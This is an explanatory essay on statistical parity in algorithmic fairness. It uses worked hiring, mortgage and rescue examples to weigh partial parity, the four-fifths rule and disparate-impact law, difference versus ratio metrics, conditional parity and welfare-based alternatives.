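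Coate and Loury generally prefer paying members of the disadvantaged group a bonus when they reach the better job. Unlike a lower standard, the bonus always increases the reward for becoming qualified, and a government could later phase it out. They make an exception when employers promote nobody from the group. A bonus can't motivate people who have no chance of earning it, so equal rates may then be the only way to make progress.

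In their model, a single employer can't change workers' incentives, because workers don't know which employer they will meet. Only a government, or employers acting together, can break the stereotype. The prospect of closing the gap is therefore a better reason for a rule across a whole labour market than for one employer to pass over 15 qualified applicants.

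## How can independence be weighed against accuracy and the other measures?

Räz treats independence as one of several fairness considerations to be balanced. An employer with a 30-point gap in selection rates, for example, can reduce the gap without eliminating it. How strict the balance has to be depends first on what people do after measuring the gap.

### Reporting, investigating and enforcing

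An employer can report a gap, such as hiring 60% of group a and 30% of group b, without changing its decisions. If a regulator treats the gap as a reason to investigate, the employer has to explain it, and may have a good explanation. If the regulator requires equal hiring rates, the employer has to change its decisions until the rates match.

The accuracy objection applies only to enforcement, because reporting or investigating a gap doesn't make an employer pass over the 15 qualified people it would reject under equal rates. The objection about careless selection applies to all three uses, because an employer can choose group b's 45 hires at random and still report equal rates, and an investigator who looks only for gaps won't examine that employer.

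An investigator also needs a standard for what counts as a good explanation of the gap. If accurate prediction is always enough, a perfect predictor passes however large the gap is. If the employer also has to show that no injustice contributed to the gap, few employers could pass, because most of the causes lie outside the firm.

An article in the National Law Review similarly distinguishes, in American law, between comparing outcomes across groups, which is a statistical method, and theories of what makes an employer liable. A large gap that an employer can't explain may be evidence of intentional discrimination as well as of a harmful effect.

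### Closing part of a gap

Hertweck and colleagues point out that a decision-maker can also enforce independence partially, to leave room for another goal such as profit or saving lives. In the hiring example, suppose an employer with 90 jobs and a perfect predictor moves k jobs from group a to group b. It then hires 60 − k people from group a and 30 + k from group b. Each move replaces a qualified person from group a with an unqualified person from group b, so k moves narrow the gap in hiring rates by 2k percentage points and add 2k errors.

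| k | Selection rates (a, b) | Gap | Ratio | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60%, 30% | 30 points | 0.50 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 55%, 35% | 20 points | 0.64 | 10 | 95% |
| 10 | 50%, 40% | 10 points | 0.80 | 20 | 90% |
| 15 | 45%, 45% | 0 points | 1.00 | 30 | 85% |

Each percentage point closed adds one error, so accuracy alone gives no reason to stop halfway. The reason for closing the gap may give one. If injustice produced 20 of the 30 points, k = 10 removes those 20 and leaves the other 10. Ten qualified people then lose their offers, instead of 15 under full equality, but they have the same complaint.

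When predictions are imperfect, the first steps toward independence reduce accuracy less than the last ones. Suppose the employer knows only each applicant's chance of being qualified, and these chances range evenly from 30% to 90% in group a and from 0% to 60% in group b. The averages are still 60% and 30%. To get as many qualified people as possible from 90 hires, the employer hires everyone with a chance above 48%, which means 70 people from group a and 20 from group b. About 59 of the 90 will be qualified.

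Moving one job from group a to group b now has almost no effect on the expected number of qualified staff, because the person who loses it and the person who gains it both have close to a 48% chance of being qualified. Moving ten jobs lowers the expected number by 0.6. Moving 20, which brings the rates to 50% and 40%, lowers it by 2.4, and moving 25, which equalises them, lowers it by 3.75. Halving the gap lowers it by only a quarter as much as removing the gap does. An employer that gives some weight to both equal rates and accuracy therefore has good reason to close at least part of the gap.

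### The four-fifths rule

With 50 and 40 hires, group b's selection rate is exactly four fifths of group a's, which is the limit in the American four-fifths rule. The rule divides the lower hiring rate by the higher one. If the result is below 0.8, the employer may be liable for disparate impact, which means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than another. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978.

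Hertweck and colleagues describe the rule as statistical parity with some leeway, and stress that it is only a rule of thumb. It can't be more than that because one decision can change the ratio substantially when few people apply. If ten people from each group apply and the employer hires five from the first and three from the second, the ratio is 0.6. Hiring one more person from the second group raises it to 0.8.

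Under the Guidelines, an employer whose ratio is too low must justify the hiring procedure, and may keep it if a study shows that it relates to job performance. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, has a similar structure. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, and the employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact that the employer refuses to adopt. An employer with a perfect predictor would fail the four-fifths test at 60 and 30 hires but should win the case, because no alternative with a smaller impact would be equally effective.

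Makers of hiring software have instead treated the rule as a hard constraint, according to research by Manish Raghavan and others that Hertweck and colleagues cite. The online demonstration of AIF360, a toolkit for checking models for bias, likewise counts statistical parity as satisfied when the ratio reaches four fifths. Software with this constraint would change the perfect predictor's 60 and 30 hires to 50 and 40, introducing 20 errors before anyone had asked whether the gap was justified.

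The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. Under the EEOC's *National Enforcement Plan* (2026), approved in June, the agency will not bring or continue disparate-impact lawsuits and will drop the theory from its investigations as far as possible. The same month, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. OPM, the federal personnel office, has removed them from its hiring regulations, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has submitted its own withdrawal plan to the White House for review. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the statute hasn't changed. Brooks, DeGroff and Scroggins (2026) note that private plaintiffs, state attorneys general and state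 civil rights agencies can still bring claims.

The Office of Legal Counsel argues, in effect, that investigating gaps turns into enforcing equality. An employer that expects an expensive legal defence has a reason to remove the gap in advance by taking race into account. The Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for one type of validation study that an employer can use in its defence. The software vendors' behaviour suggests that this pressure to remove gaps is real.

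However, the strength of this pressure depends on how hard it is to justify a gap, and the proposed correction would make that much easier. On the Office's reading, employers can be liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job. This standard might have allowed the diploma requirement in *Griggs*, which sounded plausible but had little to do with performance. Asking employers for simple evidence that a requirement predicts performance would reduce the pressure and still catch such cases. The Office also accepts that statistics can help to prove intentional discrimination, so comparing selection rates would still have a legal use under its reading.

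Information about gaps may also become scarcer. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Rescission of Data Collection Leaves White House Review* (2026) describes a plan to stop requiring large employers to report the race and gender of their workforce, and the Federal Register (2026) invited comments on it until August 24. These reports can suggest where to look for gaps, but they can't establish whether an employer satisfies independence, because they show who works for a company, not what share of each group's applicants it hired. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep checking for disparate impact because liability will outlast the Guidelines.

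### Difference or ratio?

The four-fifths rule limits the ratio between two selection rates, while many researchers limit the difference. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, asked five sets of researchers why they had used the difference, and all five answered that earlier work had done so. A simple formula connects the two measures:

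1 − ratio = difference ÷ larger rate

With rates of 50% and 40%, for example, the difference is 0.1 and the ratio is 0.8, which falls short of 1 by 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. This shortfall is always at least as large as the difference, because it is the difference divided by the larger rate, which is never above 1. A limit on the shortfall therefore also limits the difference, but the difference can be small at almost any ratio. Yeh and colleagues recommend the ratio for this reason, unless a particular application favours the difference.

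The choice matters most when rates are very low or very high:

| Selection rates (a, b) | Difference | Ratio of selection rates | Ratio of rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 40% | 10 points | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 5%, 4% | 1 point | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2%, 1% | 1 point | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 98%, 96% | 2 points | 0.98 | 0.50 |

An employer that hires 2% of one group and 1% of the other would pass almost any limit on the difference in selection rates, although applicants from the first group are twice as likely to be hired. The ratio shows this disparity, but its weakness is that it depends on whether one counts selections or rejections. In the last row, the ratio of selection rates is nearly 1, yet members of group b are twice as likely to be rejected. The difference is 2 points whether one counts selections or rejections.

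Whether to use the difference or the ratio between selection rates depends on why the gap matters. Anyone who wants equal rates so that groups benefit equally on average should limit the difference, because the gap in average benefit is proportional to it. An investigator looking for discrimination in hiring for a job with hundreds of applicants per place learns more from the ratio.

### Equal rates among similar applicants

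Conditional statistical parity limits the comparison to people who are alike in some legitimate attribute, L. Formally, it is the statement D ⊥ A | L, so that for every value l of the attribute,

P(D = 1 | L = l, A = a) = P(D = 1 | L = l, A = b)

Suppose an employer treats a university degree as a legitimate factor in hiring, and hires 80% of applicants with a degree and 20% of those without, whatever their group. In group a, 50 of 100 applicants have a degree, so the employer hires 40 with a degree and 10 without. In group b, 25 of 100 have a degree, so it hires 20 with a degree and 15 without. The selection rates are 50% for group a and 35% for group b, but the criterion holds because the difference in degrees accounts for the whole gap.

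Independence and separation are both special cases of conditional statistical parity, which requires decisions to be independent of group membership among people with the same legitimate attribute L. Independence uses no legitimate attribute and separation uses the outcome Y as L, so choosing L settles much of the dispute between the measures. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz define the criterion by a set of "legitimate features" in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, but an employer cannot determine from such a definition which features belong in the set.

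The lawyers' disagreement about job-relatedness concerns the same question. Under the Guidelines, employers had to show, mainly through validation studies, that a requirement was job-related. The Office of Legal Counsel presumes that aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks are job-related. A degree could meet both standards and still be objectionable if members of group b couldn't afford university. Someone who thinks unjust inequality can make equal rates obligatory would then leave the degree out of L, even though it predicts performance, while someone who thinks university fees aren't the employer's responsibility would include it.

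An employer can also abuse the criterion by choosing attributes that explain a gap away. In a segregated city, if the employer compares only people with the same postcode, hardly anyone can be compared with someone from the other group. Adding many harmless attributes has a similar effect, because ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 possible combinations, and the hiring example has only 200 applicants. The employer should therefore have to justify each attribute separately, on grounds other than its effect on the gap.

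### Maximising welfare instead of equalising rates

None of these limits takes account of how much people gain or lose from a decision. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, regard this as a weakness of parity measures in general. They ask instead which decisions maximise a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's benefit in a single number. Their formula, alpha fairness, adds up the following term for each person's benefit u:

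u^(1 − α) ÷ (1 − α)

When α = 1, the logarithm of u replaces this term. The number α sets how much extra weight worse-off people get. At α = 0, only the total benefit counts, and as α grows, the formula gets closer to measuring only the benefit to the worst-off.

Chen and colleagues find that this approach can justify demographic parity or equalized odds under certain conditions, but often requires departing from both. They also find that equal predictive values are of limited use.

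The rescue drone case, in which a flight saves five people in the city but only one in the suburbs, shows how both results can arise. If u is a group's chance of rescue, the best policy makes the city group's chance 5^(1/α) times as high as the suburban group's:

| α | Flights to city, suburbs | Chance of rescue for orange, green | People saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120, 0 | 60%, 0% | 600 |
| 1 | 60, 60 | 30%, 6% | 360 |
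| 2 | 37, 83 | 18.5%, 8.3% | 268 |
| No limit | 20, 100 | 10%, 10% | 200 |

Equal chances are best only as α grows without limit. But if a flight saved the same number of people in both places, equal chances would be best for every α above 0. The best policy therefore departs from parity because a decision does more good in one group than in the other.

The result also depends on what u measures. If u measures each individual's outcome, and every survivor counts the same, the best policy is to save the most people, whatever α is. The formula doesn't determine whether a group's chances matter in addition to the number of survivors, so its users have to decide that first. A welfare calculation also requires an estimate of what each decision is worth to the people it affects, while comparing selection rates requires only a list of decisions. These estimates are most worth making where a favourable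 decision can do harm, as in lending.

### Combining equal rates with equal errors

When base rates differ, an informative rule that satisfies independence can't fully satisfy separation or sufficiency. But it can satisfy half of each. In the hiring example, an employer that knows who is qualified and hires the best people from each group gets these results:

| Hired from each group | Measures that are equal | Measures that differ (a, b) |
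|---|---|---|
| 30 | False positive rate, positive predictive value | True positive rate (50%, 100%), false omission rate (43%, 0%) |
| 45 | None | All four |
| 60 | True positive rate, false omission rate | False positive rate (0%, 43%), positive predictive value (100%, 50%) |

Makhlouf and colleagues make the general point that predictive values and selection rates can both be equal across groups even when base rates differ. An employer that wants equal rates and cares most about qualified applicants should hire 60 from each group if it has enough places, because this also satisfies equal opportunity. A compromise of 45 satisfies neither half of either criterion.

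*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) shows the conflict between independence and separation on a graph of true positive rates against false positive rates. For each group, the decision rules with a given selection rate lie on a straight line. When base rates differ, the two groups' lines for the same selection rate cross only at the point that represents a lottery.

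Their example is a bank that receives 8,000 mortgage applications and has time to examine only some of them. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers who apply would repay on time, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 young workers. The table compares four ways of choosing which applications to examine:

| What is equal across groups | Selection rates (experienced, young) | True positive rates | False positive rates |
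|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, by lottery | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| Both error rates | 43%, 34% | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% |
| Selection and true positive rates | 30%, 30% | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% |
| Selection and false positive rates | 35%, 35% | 45%, 80% | 30%, 30% |

The third option looks attractive here because good applicants from both groups have the same 70% chance of an examination, and the main drawback is that bank staff spend more time on young applicants who won't repay. The option would look worse if a false positive did serious harm, such as leading to a fraud investigation. Bargh and colleagues therefore recommend deciding which errors matter in a given setting before enforcing statistical parity.

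Baumann, Hannák and Heitz calculated the most profitable decision rules under several fairness criteria. Under independence or equal opportunity, the decision-maker sets a minimum score for each group and selects everyone above it. Under equal predictive values, the most profitable rule sometimes sets a maximum score for one group, which excludes its highest-scoring members.

For example, suppose every applicant in group b has a 60% chance of being qualified, and hiring such a person is profitable. In group a, 40 people have a 90% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. If the employer has enough places for everyone, it will hire all of group b, so the chances of the people it hires from group a must average 60% too. The largest such selection contains all 60 weaker applicants and only 20 of the 40 stronger ones. Full sufficiency also treats people unfairly within every group but one. Independence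 has an advantage over sufficiency here, because it never gives an employer a reason to pass over the best people in a group.

### Checking decisions when nobody records the outcome

An auditor can compare selection rates even when outcome data are missing, as when an agency checks only some people for fraud. Bargh and colleagues, at the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, consider this the main practical advantage of statistical parity. Dutch researchers have used the measure to study checks on student grants and the overrepresentation of minorities in criminal justice, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends it for assessing risk profiling. The comparison works the same way in these cases, even though selection is unwelcome.

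These audits usually compare a group's share of the people selected with its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to comparing selection rates. In the mortgage example, young workers make up 25% of applicants, so equal selection rates mean they also make up 25% of the applications the bank examines. The equivalence holds only if the population is the people the agency makes decisions about, so comparing students selected for a check with all residents of the country would be a different test.

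This kind of audit can mislead. It would pass the bank's third and fourth options, which have unequal error rates, and fail the second, which has equal ones. Bargh and colleagues therefore urge auditors to find out whether base rates differ before relying on the result. An agency can do this by checking a random sample of people from each group, including people its program did not select. If the base rates are similar, real differences in fraud can't explain a large gap in selection rates. If they differ, the agency can use the same sample to estimate the error rates and see which group bears more of the mistakes.
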